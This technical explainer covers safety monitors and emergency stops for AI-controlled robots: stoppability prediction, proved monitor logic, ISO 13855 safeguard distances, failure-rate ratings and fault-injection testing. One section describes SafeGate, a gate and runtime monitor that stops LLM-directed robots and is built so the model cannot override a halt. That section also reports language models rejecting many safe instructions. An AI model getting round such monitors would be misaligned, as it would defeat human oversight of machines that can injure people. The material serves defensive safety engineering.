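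A monitor can also calculate at run time which positions the machine could reach next. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, a car switches to its safety controller if the positions it could reach overlap with an obstacle or with positions another vehicle could reach. This method adapts to the situation, but it takes computing power and may not finish in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes designs that revert to a stored safe sequence of commands when such a check times out. It concludes that any safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can characterise the states from which the fallback can recover.

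### PRISM: predicting whether a humanoid can stop

A biped's emergency stop is a controlled movement that may fail. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a neural network that predicts whether a stop would succeed if it began now. The paper defines *V*(*x*) as the probability that the emergency stop brings the robot from state *x* to a set stopping pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. A state is *safely stoppable* if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold.

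Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a humanoid with 29 joints, and measuring it on the real robot would mean many falls. The team therefore recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid picking up an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it across a room and releasing it. They loaded moments from these runs into a simulator, triggered the stop and noted whether it succeeded. They trained the network on the results and, over repeated rounds, added more examples of the kinds of states it had misjudged.

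The stop would have failed at about 28% of the moments sampled evenly from the simulated runs. This typically happened when the robot was standing still and its upper body hit something while moving to the stopping pose, because the fallback had no information about the robot's surroundings. A monitor can flag these moments, but the robot can't pick anything up if it has to stop whenever it reaches towards the cart. A fallback that first draws the arms back safely is a better remedy. Sun and colleagues likewise suggest using the failures to improve the fallback, or adding another controller that first returns the robot to a state where it can stop safely.

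| Test of PRISM | Unstoppable states it identified | Stoppable states it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, after 54 runs | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Five new runs on the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| Simulation, higher floor friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |

The rows come from differently trained versions of the network, so only the broad pattern is comparable. In the second row, the states came from the real robot, but the simulator still determined whether each stop would have succeeded. PRISM missed about one unstoppable state in 17 in that test. The last row is relevant to any change in the floor or the soles of the robot's feet. With more grip, the abrupt stop tipped the robot over the edges of its feet, a kind of failure that the network hadn't learned. The version in that test identified 88.8% of unstoppable states at normal friction.

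Sun and colleagues argue that identifying more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. For a safety function that people rarely need, SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands, which may explain the comparison. But that limit applies to the whole function, and the design process must also meet the standard. A score on simulated states from one task can't show that either requirement is met. The team also hasn't yet connected PRISM to the switch that would trigger a stop. Another limit is that the robot stops in a standing pose and still needs power to stay upright.

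### LeanSafeHRC: proving the monitor's logic

The logic of a simple monitor can be verified by mathematical proof. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, used Lean 4, a programming language that also checks proofs, to write a monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so there is no separate program that might differ from the proved version.

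The monitor receives the distance to a person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal, among other inputs. It classifies the risk by distance and raises the level if another reading requires it. Each level has one action:

| Risk | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Person at a safe distance | Continue |
| Warning | Person inside the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
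| Danger | Person inside the stop distance, or contact force too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal active | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems for every possible set of thresholds and readings. The monitor never selects an action that its safety policy forbids at the current risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if it has classified the risk as safe. It always selects the mildest action that the policy allows. In seven example scenarios, from an empty workspace to an emergency, the monitor selected the expected actions.

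These guarantees are useful because a programmer can easily put the rules in the wrong order and let a mild warning override an emergency. But the theorems hold for every set of thresholds, including useless ones. If somebody sets both distances to zero, the monitor treats a person 10 centimetres away as safe, and all three theorems still hold. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever builds the application.

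The proof also takes the monitor's readings as given. If the camera freezes and keeps reporting a distance of 3 metres, the monitor is correct, based on that reading, to let the robot continue, even if a worker is standing in front of it. To extend the guarantee to the real distance, the assessor needs a limit on how wrong and how old a reading can be. Suppose readings can be off by 10 centimetres and 0.1 seconds old. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers 15 centimetres in that time, so the stop distance has to grow by 25 centimetres, from about 76 to about 101, and by more if the person is walking towards the robot. A frozen camera's error has no limit, so no margin is large enough to cover it, and other monitors have to detect the fault.

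The theorems likewise cover only the command, not whether the drives carry out a protective stop or whether that stop is safe for the machine. Rashid evaluated each set of readings on its own, without predicting the next one, and hasn't yet connected the monitor to a robot or live sensors.

### SafeGate: contracts for robots run by language models

Some robots use a language model to turn an instruction such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" into a series of actions. If the daughter is two years old, limits on the robot's speed and force would not prevent it from handing her the hot coffee. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which is designed to address such hazards by checking the instruction before the robot acts and monitoring the robot during the task.

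A language model lists the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person. SafeGate matches them to a library of templates written by people. Fixed rules then accept the instruction, reject it or ask for more information. For an accepted task, SafeGate compiles the matching templates into a contract with three kinds of condition:

- *Invariants* must hold throughout the task, for example that the cup stays upright.
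- *Guards* must hold before a particular action, for example that an adult is present before the robot hands over the cup.
- *Abort conditions* stop the task at once, for example if a child comes within reach of the hot cup.

Software first checks the planned actions against the contract. During execution, the monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. Any violation halts the task permanently, and the monitor rejects every later action, so the language model can't override the stop.

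In a test with 230 instructions, SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, accepted 26% and 39% of the unsafe instructions. The language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, working alone, accepted no unsafe instructions but only 51.8% and 12.0% of the safe ones. Even with no errors in 100 cases, the true rate of accepting unsafe instructions could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. These figures measure only the initial gate. Obi and colleagues also tested the runtime monitor on a real robot but report only qualitative results, which don't show how often it would miss a violation.

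The comparison also depends on the choice of test. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. In a separate simulation by Obi and colleagues, RoboGuard let through 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. Its prewritten rules did not cover many of those hazards, which came from missing information or from what would happen after the task. SafeGate could similarly miss hazards outside its own benchmark, because its contract contains no condition for a hazard that its language model fails to list.

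The monitor also checks only between actions. If "carry the box to shelf 12" counts as one action and takes 20 seconds, and a worker steps into the aisle after 2 seconds, the next check could be 18 seconds away. The robot therefore needs a separate, much faster monitor for people and collisions. After a permanent halt, the robot also can't put down the coffee or the box it is holding, because it rejects every later action. A designer would have to give the fallback a safe way to set the object down, outside the language model's control.

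### Balancing false alarms against late stops

A monitor that is sensitive enough to catch every danger will also stop the machine unnecessarily. Suppose the warehouse robot's person detector checks 30 images a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It makes 108,000 checks an hour, so the robot stops unnecessarily about once every nine hours. A warehouse with 100 such robots would have an unnecessary stop every five or six minutes. Staff who have to restart robots that often may look for a way to switch the detector off.

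The designer could require three alarms in a row before a stop. Three false alarms in a row would almost never occur if they were unrelated, but a reflection or a coat on a hook can look like a person in many consecutive images, so the real improvement is likely to be much smaller. The rule also delays every necessary stop by at least two image intervals, or about 67 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 10 centimetres. This delay uses part of the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to possible harm if no safety mechanism acts.

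The delay is longest for people who are hard to see. Suppose the detector has a 50% chance of recognising a kneeling worker in each image, independently of the other images. On average, it needs two images to raise one alarm, but 14 to raise three in a row. The extra 12 images take 0.4 seconds, during which the robot moves 60 centimetres closer to the worker. Test results for single images would not reveal this delay, so the assessor should measure the time from a person's appearance to the stop command, especially for people in awkward positions.

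ASTM advises designers to set the trigger threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate and to state that rate in the specification. For the warehouse robot, a graduated response avoids much of the conflict between limiting false alarms and braking early. The robot starts to brake at the first alarm and resumes its speed if the next two images are clear. A single false alarm slows it by about 0.13 metres per second, and it loses no braking distance if a person is really there.

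## Calculating whether the stop is fast and reliable enough

A machine with a well-chosen safe state can still reach it too late, or reach it during the test but fail to do so a year later. The assessor therefore calculates how far the machine and any person nearby can move before the danger ends, and how often the parts that stop the machine will fail.

### The time available after a fault

The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time from a fault to possible harm if no safety mechanism acts. The term comes from ISO 26262, but the idea applies to any machine. The time to detect the fault plus the time to reach the safe state must be shorter than this interval (Mauser and Wagner, *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024).

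Suppose a fault makes the warehouse robot's gripper close on a technician's fingers, and the force becomes harmful after 0.2 seconds. If the robot detects the excess current in 0.05 seconds and cuts the gripper's power 0.05 seconds later, it has 0.1 seconds to spare.

The rule is harder to apply to a machine that needs time to slow down. Suppose the AI program crashes while the robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards a worker standing 1 metre away. With no safety mechanism, the robot would hit her after 0.67 seconds. The watchdog takes 0.05 seconds to trip, the brakes start to act 0.1 seconds later, and braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 0.75 seconds, for a total of 0.9 seconds. Under a literal reading of the rule, this design fails, although the robot stops after 79 centimetres, 21 centimetres short of the worker. The 0.67 seconds is calculated for a robot that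 keeps its full speed, but this one slows down as it brakes. For moving machines, it is more accurate to compare the stopping distance with the distance to the person.

The end of the interval is also hard to determine. According to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, car engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, visibility and other factors. The event begins when the score passes a threshold, and the shortest interval found for a hazard becomes its fault-tolerant time interval. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but an assessor can see that choice.

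ISO 26262 also requires developers to divide the interval into parts but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). Detection alone can take a negligible share of the interval or far too much of it. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports detection times for four faults in a robot safety system. The last column shows how far the warehouse robot would travel during each detection time.

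| Fault | Detection time | Travel at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network processor hangs | 2.04 ms | 3 mm |
| Supply voltage drops | 38.45 ms | 6 cm |
| "Alive" signal stops | 51.87 ms | 8 cm |
| Sensor fault | 2,010.45 ms | 3 m |

Most of the time in the last two rows is a deliberate wait, of 50 milliseconds and 2 seconds respectively, to avoid false alarms from brief disturbances. That system has a second computing node that keeps working, so slow detection isn't necessarily dangerous if the second node doesn't rely on the faulty sensor. A robot with only one node could drive 3 metres on bad data before it began to react.

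Delays also build up between parts. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists a limit on the total delay from sensor to actuator as a separate requirement, because the total can be too long even when every part meets its own deadline. For example, if each part runs every 50 milliseconds but they are out of step, a reading can wait up to 50 milliseconds at each handover. Five handovers can then add up to 0.25 seconds without any part being late. Mauser and Wagner note that moving a function onto one central computer shortens such delays, but a failure of that computer can then disable everything.

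### How far away the safeguard must be

ISO 13855 turns the stopping time into a distance. In the 2010 edition, the basic formula was

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

*S* is the minimum distance between the hazard and the place where the safeguard detects a person. *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, and *T* is the time from detection until the danger has ended. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the safeguard before it reacts.

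For example, a fixed robot arm might stand behind a light curtain, a row of parallel light beams that stops the arm when something interrupts a beam. A curtain with a resolution of 30 millimetres reliably detects anything at least that thick, but fingers can slip some way through. The standard allows for this with *C*, which for fine resolutions *d* is 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, or 128 millimetres here.

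The stopping time, *T*, includes the delays in the safety equipment as well as the time the arm takes to stop. For the equipment around a test cell, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives delays of 11 milliseconds for the light curtain, up to 10 for the controller's input and up to 40 for its program. If the arm then needs 300 milliseconds to stop, *T* is up to 0.361 seconds.

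For a reaching hand, *K* is 2,000 millimetres per second, which gives a distance of 850 millimetres. Because this exceeds 500 millimetres, the standard allows a recalculation at walking speed, 1,600 millimetres per second, as long as the new result is at least 500 millimetres. The distance is then 1,600 × 0.361 + 128, or about 706 millimetres.

A further 0.2 seconds of delay anywhere in the chain, whether from a slower AI model, a radio link or a worn brake, adds 320 millimetres to the required distance. A site that has already bolted the curtain to the floor at 706 millimetres would have to move it to 1,026 millimetres or speed up another part of the chain.

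The 2024 edition has a longer formula, which Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives as

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*.

*D*<sub>DS</sub> replaces *C* and is the largest of the distances by which somebody could reach over, through or under the safeguard. *Z* adds margins for the application, including measurement errors and reflections. The new edition also covers slightly coarser resolutions, from 40 to 55 millimetres. The formula for these starts at 208 millimetres, the same value the older term gives at 40. The minimum distance for the curtain therefore remains 706 millimetres if nobody can reach further over or under it and no extra margin applies.

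A sensor's resolution may matter as much as its response time. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) calculates distances for a camera or laser system mounted above a robot with a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. If the system can detect objects 55 millimetres thick, it can recognise an upper arm, and the required distance is 973 millimetres. At 70 millimetres it can't reliably detect an arm, so the calculation has to allow for a whole outstretched arm already being inside the zone, and the distance rises to 1,450 millimetres. The extra 477 millimetres is about as far as a person walks during the 0.3-second stopping time. A team that speeds up its vision model by shrinking the images could therefore need more space.

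The ISO 13855 formula also assumes that people are at least 14 and aren't running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.08 metres in 0.361 seconds, compared with 0.58 metres at walking speed. If people run on a site, the assessor needs a different *K* or a physical barrier.

### Stopping times that vary

On new machinery, a team can calculate *T* or measure it. Pilz says that a measured *T* is the highest of ten readings. That is reasonable for a brake whose stopping time varies by a few per cent, but ten readings can miss an AI detector's rare slow responses. Suppose the detector's computer takes an extra 0.2 seconds on one image in every 1,000, when other programs are competing for memory. Ten readings would have a 99% chance of missing every slow response, which would make the calculated distance 320 millimetres too short.

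Designing for the longest conceivable computing time may require more space than the site has. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* calls a fixed worst-case computing time too pessimistic and the average unsafe. It recommends stating how likely the response is to exceed a given time and providing a fail-safe mechanism for the rare late responses. The system should also detect during a calculation that it may miss its deadline.

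The warehouse robot could do this by starting to brake whenever the detector hasn't returned a result within 0.1 seconds. The assessor can then use 0.1 seconds in the distance calculation, however long the slowest image takes to process. Like the watchdog, this timer has to run outside the AI computer.

### When the machine is moving too

A person and a mobile robot can approach each other. The 2024 edition therefore adds a term for how far the hazard moves after detection. If the robot doesn't speed up in the meantime, the term is

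*S*<sub>M</sub> = *v*₀ × *T* − (*b*/2) × *t*<sub>m</sub>²,

where *v*₀ is its starting speed, *b* its deceleration and *t*<sub>m</sub> the time it spends braking. For the warehouse robot at 1.5 metres per second, this comes to the same 71 centimetres as its stop in front of the shelf. In the 0.85 seconds that the stop takes, a worker walking towards the robot covers 1.36 metres. The robot has to detect her at least 2.07 metres away, nearly three times its own stopping distance.

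The distance must also include the worker's reach, because the scanner detects only her legs. DGUV allows 1.2 metres for someone who bends over a horizontal zone with an arm stretched out, depending on the zone's height. That would bring the total to almost 3.3 metres.

Braking can also weaken with use, and the new edition includes a margin for this on moving machinery. If the robot's deceleration falls to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot and the worker together cover 2.66 metres before it stops, 59 centimetres more than before. About 40 of those centimetres come from the worker, who has more time to walk, so an assessor who measures only the robot's stopping distance would miss most of the increase.

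### A car at motorway speed

A car's stopping distance, like the warehouse robot's, is the distance it travels while reacting plus the braking distance *v*²/(2*a*). Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and needs 0.5 seconds to react. It travels 15 metres before it brakes. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 112.5 metres, for a total of 127.5 metres.

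| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 127.5 m |
| Reaction takes 0.7 seconds | 133.5 m |
| Slippery road limits braking to 2 m/s² | 240 m |
| Car is 25% heavier, with the same braking force | 155.6 m |
| Speed halved to 15 m/s | 35.6 m |

The effect of a payload depends on what limits the braking. If the brakes are already producing all the force they can, a heavier car slows less quickly, as in the table. If the tyres are about to slide, the extra weight also presses them harder onto the road, so the deceleration changes much less. The payload may still affect braking by heating the brakes or shifting weight from one axle to the other. The assessor needs to test with the heaviest permitted load as well as on the worst permitted road.

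How far away the AI can recognise an obstacle limits how fast the car can safely drive. If that distance is 100 metres, the car in the first row hits the obstacle at nearly 15 metres per second, even though everything works as designed. It could stop in time from about 26 metres per second on the normal road, but only from 19 on the slippery one. The car therefore has to estimate the grip, or assume it is poor, before it needs to brake.

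### How often the stop may fail

*PFH* is the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function, per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the stop when somebody needs it, so a fault that halts the robot unnecessarily doesn't count. Older editions of ISO 13849-1 called PFH a probability. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the new wording doesn't change the calculation.

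ISO 13849-1 gives each performance level (PL) a range of PFH values. The table below shows the corresponding safety integrity levels (SIL) from IEC 62061, and its right-hand column converts the PFH values into years of continuous operation.

| PFH | PL | SIL | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | – | 1.1 to 11 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
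| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | More than 1,140 years |

These times are shorter for a large fleet. A hundred robots running day and night, each with a PFH just under 10⁻⁶, would together have nearly one dangerous failure a year. Such a failure hurts someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone notices it's broken.

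A PFH in the right range isn't enough for a rating, because the standard also has requirements for structure, software and systematic faults. Cars have a separate scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), an ASIL is primarily about avoiding systematic faults, although it also has numerical targets for random hardware failures. An assessor therefore can't convert a SIL into an ASIL by comparing failure rates.

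*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the machine's own checks detect. Suppose the contactor that cuts the robot's motor supply fails dangerously once in a million hours. With 60% coverage, 40% of those failures stay hidden until somebody needs the stop, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 99% coverage, the rate falls to 10⁻⁸ per hour. This calculation assumes that the machine responds safely to a detected failure, such as by opening a second contactor.

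The *category* describes the structure behind the figures:

- Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and one fault can disable it. Category 1 reduces the chance of that by using well-tried components.
- Category 2 adds tests to the single channel, with at least 60% coverage.
- Category 3 continues to work after any single fault, usually because it has two channels.
- Category 4 also continues to work when undetected faults accumulate, and needs 99% coverage.

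Category 2 is hard to achieve on a robot that often has to stop for people. According to DGUV, the tests must run at least 100 times as often as people need the stop, unless a test runs at the moment of need and still prevents the hazard. If the warehouse robot has to stop for people 30 times an hour, it needs a test every 1.2 seconds. A controller can check its own electronics that often, but the robot can't keep testing its brakes against the motors while it works.

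Common-cause failures limit how much a second channel can reduce PFH. If a tenth of the undetected dangerous failures disable both channels at once, the pair's PFH is at least a tenth of a single channel's.

### Adding up an emergency stop

When a stop needs every subsystem to work, a dangerous failure in any one of them disables it, so the stop's frequency of dangerous failure is the sum of theirs. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, quote a published Siemens calculation for a stop made up of an emergency-stop button, a safety controller and two contactors that cut the power.

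| Link | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: the controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Both totals are low enough for PL e or SIL 3. The ISO 13849-1 total corresponds to one dangerous failure about every 15,500 years. But the two standards' figures for the same contactors differ by a factor of five. The results depend on the method as well as the hardware, so the second and third digits mean little.

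The sum also ends at the contactors, which cut the power. That is sufficient for a machine that is harmless without power, but once the power is cut, only the brake holds up the warehouse robot's lift. If the brake is part of the stop, the sum must include a figure for it too.

The PFH of a complete stop can't be calculated if the figure for one link is missing. In Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell, the robot's own balancing software replaces the contactors, and nobody has established a PFH for it. The button and the controller add up to about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is only a lower limit. The total could be slightly higher or a million times higher. If a designer leaves the software out of the table or enters zero for it, the stop gets an excellent rating even though its PFH is unknown.

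Manufacturers sometimes publish the figures for their part of the chain. The manuals for three series of arms from Doosan Robotics give the same emergency-stop rating but different ratings for the protective stop:

| Arm | Emergency stop | Protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| Doosan Robotics P-series | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ (PL e) | 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) |
| Doosan Robotics A-series | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ (PL e) | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) |
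| Doosan Robotics E-series | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ (PL e) | 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) |

On the E-series, the protective stop has a dangerous-failure rate 16 times that of the emergency stop. But the protective stop works without anyone pressing a button, and Doosan Robotics describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, not a safeguard. An assessor who looked only at the emergency stop's PL e rating would overestimate the protection of a person who walks up to the arm.

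All three protective stops have PL d, but they leave different amounts of the PFH limit for the customer's equipment. The E-series stop alone uses 46% of that limit. If the customer connects a scanner and controller with a combined PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 1.06 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for PL d. With the same equipment, the P-series total is 7.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d.

All these calculations also assume constant failure rates. A draft ISO technical report on other formulas for PFH makes the same assumption and leaves users to check that it suits their system. Brakes and contactors wear out, so their failure figures are valid only for a limited number of operations or years. The maintenance plan has to require replacing the part when it reaches that limit, or the calculated PFH no longer applies to the machine.

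### When the AI misses a person and nothing is broken

A person detector can miss a kneeling worker even when its hardware works perfectly. The calculation above gives this error a frequency of zero because no part has failed. ISO 26262 does not cover such errors either. According to DGUV, the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI.

Suppose the warehouse robot meets a person once an hour, and its detector misses one person in 10,000. The stop then fails to start about 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is 100 times the upper limit of PL d. If the rest of the chain is as reliable as the Siemens example, the detector's misses outnumber that part of the chain's dangerous hardware failures by more than 13,000 to one, so better contactors would make no noticeable difference.

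The comparison is only a reference point, because the standards don't define a PL for such errors. The result also depends on how often people appear. In an aisle where the robot meets 30 people an hour, the same detector fails 3 × 10⁻³ times an hour. A supplier can't convert a miss rate per person into an hourly rate without knowing how many people the robot meets per hour at the site.

A miss doesn't always injure somebody, since the worker may step aside or the robot may be turning off anyway. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models this for automated vehicles. In the model, a perception failure can lead to a serious accident when the vehicle should brake hard, or a minor one when it should brake gently. The model produced visibly more accidents when perception failed once in 1,000 times than when it failed once in 10,000. The assessor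 may allow for the share of misses that end harmlessly, but needs evidence for that share, not just an assumption that people will get out of the way.

ISO 21448 covers such errors in road vehicles, and its approach also applies to the warehouse. The developer looks for *triggering conditions*, circumstances in which a limitation of the system leads to dangerous behaviour. For each known condition, the developer improves the system or restricts its use, and tests it in that condition. The developer then tests more widely to find conditions that nobody has thought of. The standard sets no general limit on how often a system may err, so the developer must propose and justify one.

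Suppose 1% of the robot's encounters are with people kneeling in dim light, and the detector misses one in 200 of them. It misses one in 20,000 of everyone else. The overall rate is then about one miss in 10,000 encounters, and half of the misses come from 1% of the encounters. Lamps on the shelves might lower the miss rate for kneeling workers to one in 20,000 as well, which would halve the total. At one encounter an hour, the result would still be 50 times the upper limit of PL d, but the team would know that it now has to look for improvements beyond the kneeling workers.

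### Why testing alone takes three million hours

A team might hope to skip the analysis and simply run the robot until the record speaks for itself. If dangerous errors occur independently at a constant rate, the formula for faultless encounters also works for failure-free hours. To support a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence, the required time is

*t* = −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours.

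One robot running continuously would need 342 years to complete 3 million failure-free hours, and a hundred robots would need nearly three and a half years. If one dangerous error occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. For PL e, the failure-free requirement is ten times as long, 30 million hours.

As with single encounters, the hours must resemble the real job, so driving through an empty warehouse at night doesn't show how well the detector works. Somebody also has to notice the errors, because if the robot misses a worker who happens to step aside, the trip may look uneventful in the log.

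Because the count restarts after each retraining, a company that updates its detector every three months would need almost 1,400 robots running continuously to complete the test before the next update.

### Ways to need fewer hours

Simulation is one of several replies developers have. If each encounter takes 10 seconds, a thousand computers running in real time can simulate three million encounters in a little over eight hours. Developers can also concentrate on rare and difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur.

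The main weakness of simulated testing is that the detector may make different mistakes on simulated images than on real ones. If simulated shadows are cleaner than real shadows, three million successes are little evidence of how well the detector works in a dim aisle. More simulated hours don't help, because they repeat the same flaw. A simulation also contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include or that its random variation happens to produce. It is therefore better for finding errors than for proving that they are rare. The team can check the simulation results by staging a sample of the same encounters with the real robot and comparing the outcomes case by case.

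The team can also break the requirement into parts that are easier to prove, such as the separate miss rates of two detectors. Here too, the result can be wrong if the misses are related. If each detector misses one person in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 makes them miss the same person 11 times as often as if their misses were unrelated. Showing directly that both miss the same person at most once in a million encounters still takes three million encounters.

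Reducing how often the robot depends on the detector is more promising. If doors and marked walkways cut encounters from one an hour to one every 100 hours, a detector that misses one person in 10,000 meets the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The team can support that miss rate with about 30,000 staged encounters. The result then depends on people using the doors and walkways, so the assessor has to check those too, including what happens when somebody props a door open.

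Developers can also use evidence from an earlier version or from the same robot at another site. A Bayesian calculation combines earlier knowledge with new data, so a suitable record can count as hours already completed. If the record counts as two million failure-free hours, one million new failure-free hours bring the total to three million.

Counting the earlier record is legitimate if the old and new systems fail in the same way. That is plausible for a contactor from the same production line, but much less certain for a retrained network or a site with different lighting and clothing. If the earlier record is irrelevant, the million new hours on their own support only a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, three times the limit. ISO 13849-1 has a similar restriction for hardware. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition does not allow complex components to count as "well-tried" parts for Category 1.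 An assessor can ask the team to calculate the result with and without the prior evidence. If the robot passes only with it, the decision depends on the two systems being alike, which needs its own evidence, such as how both versions perform on the same difficult encounters.

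## Testing the stop and judging the evidence

Staged stops can show whether the assumptions in the calculation hold for the actual warehouse robot. The calculation assumed that the watchdog trips after 50 milliseconds, that the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and that the gripper doesn't drop the box. A single run can refute any of these, but even a few hundred can't prove that the robot fails less than once in a million hours. The main technique is *fault injection*, in which a tester causes a fault on purpose and records what the machine does.

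### The test procedure

1. List the faults. The FMEA and the STPA supply most of them. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) proposes a short list that suits most mobile robots: outdated commands, a lost radio receiver, low voltage, missing sensor data, inconsistent wheel readings and a controller reset.
2. Cross the faults with what the robot may be doing and where it may be.
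3. Write down the pass criteria: the longest time and distance, the final posture, and no restart. A team that sets the limits after seeing the results can always find limits that the robot meets.
4. Inject the faults, with dummies in place of people.
5. Measure everything on a shared clock.
6. Repeat each test, and report the worst result as well as the average.

The combinations of fault, operating state and surroundings soon become too many to test. With 12 faults, 6 operating states and 5 kinds of surroundings, there are 360 combinations, and ten runs of each at 12 minutes a run would take 720 hours. A common shortcut is to cover every pair of conditions, so that each fault is tested in every state and all surroundings, and each state is tested in all surroundings. This takes 72 well-chosen combinations, or 144 hours. But some dangers need three conditions at once, such as a power cut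 on a ramp with the lift raised, so the team should add the combinations that its calculations show to be worst.

The shared clock matters because small timing errors cause errors in the measured stopping distance. If the clocks on the fault-injecting computer and the camera differ by 50 milliseconds, the distance measured at 1.5 metres per second is wrong by 7.5 centimetres. A cheap fix is a lamp in the camera's view that lights up at the moment of the fault. The AI computer's own log is a poor record because the test may crash that computer. The rover design recommends recording the detection time as well as the stopping motion, because strong new brakes could otherwise hide a slow watchdog.

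Here is a sample of the matrix for the warehouse robot. In every row, the robot must also stay upright, keep hold of any box and stand still for ten minutes. Nothing may move when the tester then restarts the AI computer, the drives and the whole robot in turn.

| Fault | What the robot is doing | Surroundings | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI program crashes | Driving at 1.5 m/s with the lift raised and the heaviest box | Dry, level floor | It stops within 79 cm |
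| AI program crashes | Swinging its arm at full speed | Dummy just beyond the arm's calculated stopping distance | The arm doesn't touch the dummy |
| Front camera repeats its last image | Driving at 1.5 m/s | Dummy slides into the aisle 2 m ahead | It stops before contact |
| Front camera goes black | Closing the gripper on a box | Dim aisle | The arm stops within 10 cm |
| Images arrive half a second late with current timestamps | Driving at 1.5 m/s | Dummy approaches at walking speed from 5 m away | It stops before contact |
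| Battery voltage drops until the AI computer restarts | Raising the heaviest box | Level floor | The lift sinks less than 5 mm |
| Battery disconnects | Driving down the steepest permitted ramp | Wet surface | It stops within the distance set for the ramp and doesn't roll |
| One of two contactors sticks closed | Driving when someone presses the stop button | Level floor | The other contactor cuts the power, and the robot refuses to restart |
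| Wheel brakes are worn to their replacement limit | Driving at 1.5 m/s when the drive power fails | Smoothest floor on the site | It stops within 90 cm |
| None | Driving at 1.5 m/s | Dummy kneels in a dim aisle | It stops before contact |

The tests in the rows with frozen and late images check that the laser scanner can stop the robot without help from the cameras. The last row covers mistakes the AI makes when nothing is broken. Failing that test is informative, but a pass is weak evidence by itself because the detector may miss only one kneeling worker in 200.

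### Simulation, test rigs and the whole machine

Testers can run the matrix in simulation, on the full machine, or on a mix of real and simulated parts. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the real control computer runs its usual software, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and calculates how the machine moves.

| Method | What it can show about a stop | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which of thousands of situations might end in a late stop | Real computing delays, worn parts, or how the hardware reacts to a fault that nobody modelled |
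| Hardware-in-the-loop | How long the real computer takes to detect a fault and command a stop | Whether the brakes obey, the robot tips over or the gripper holds |
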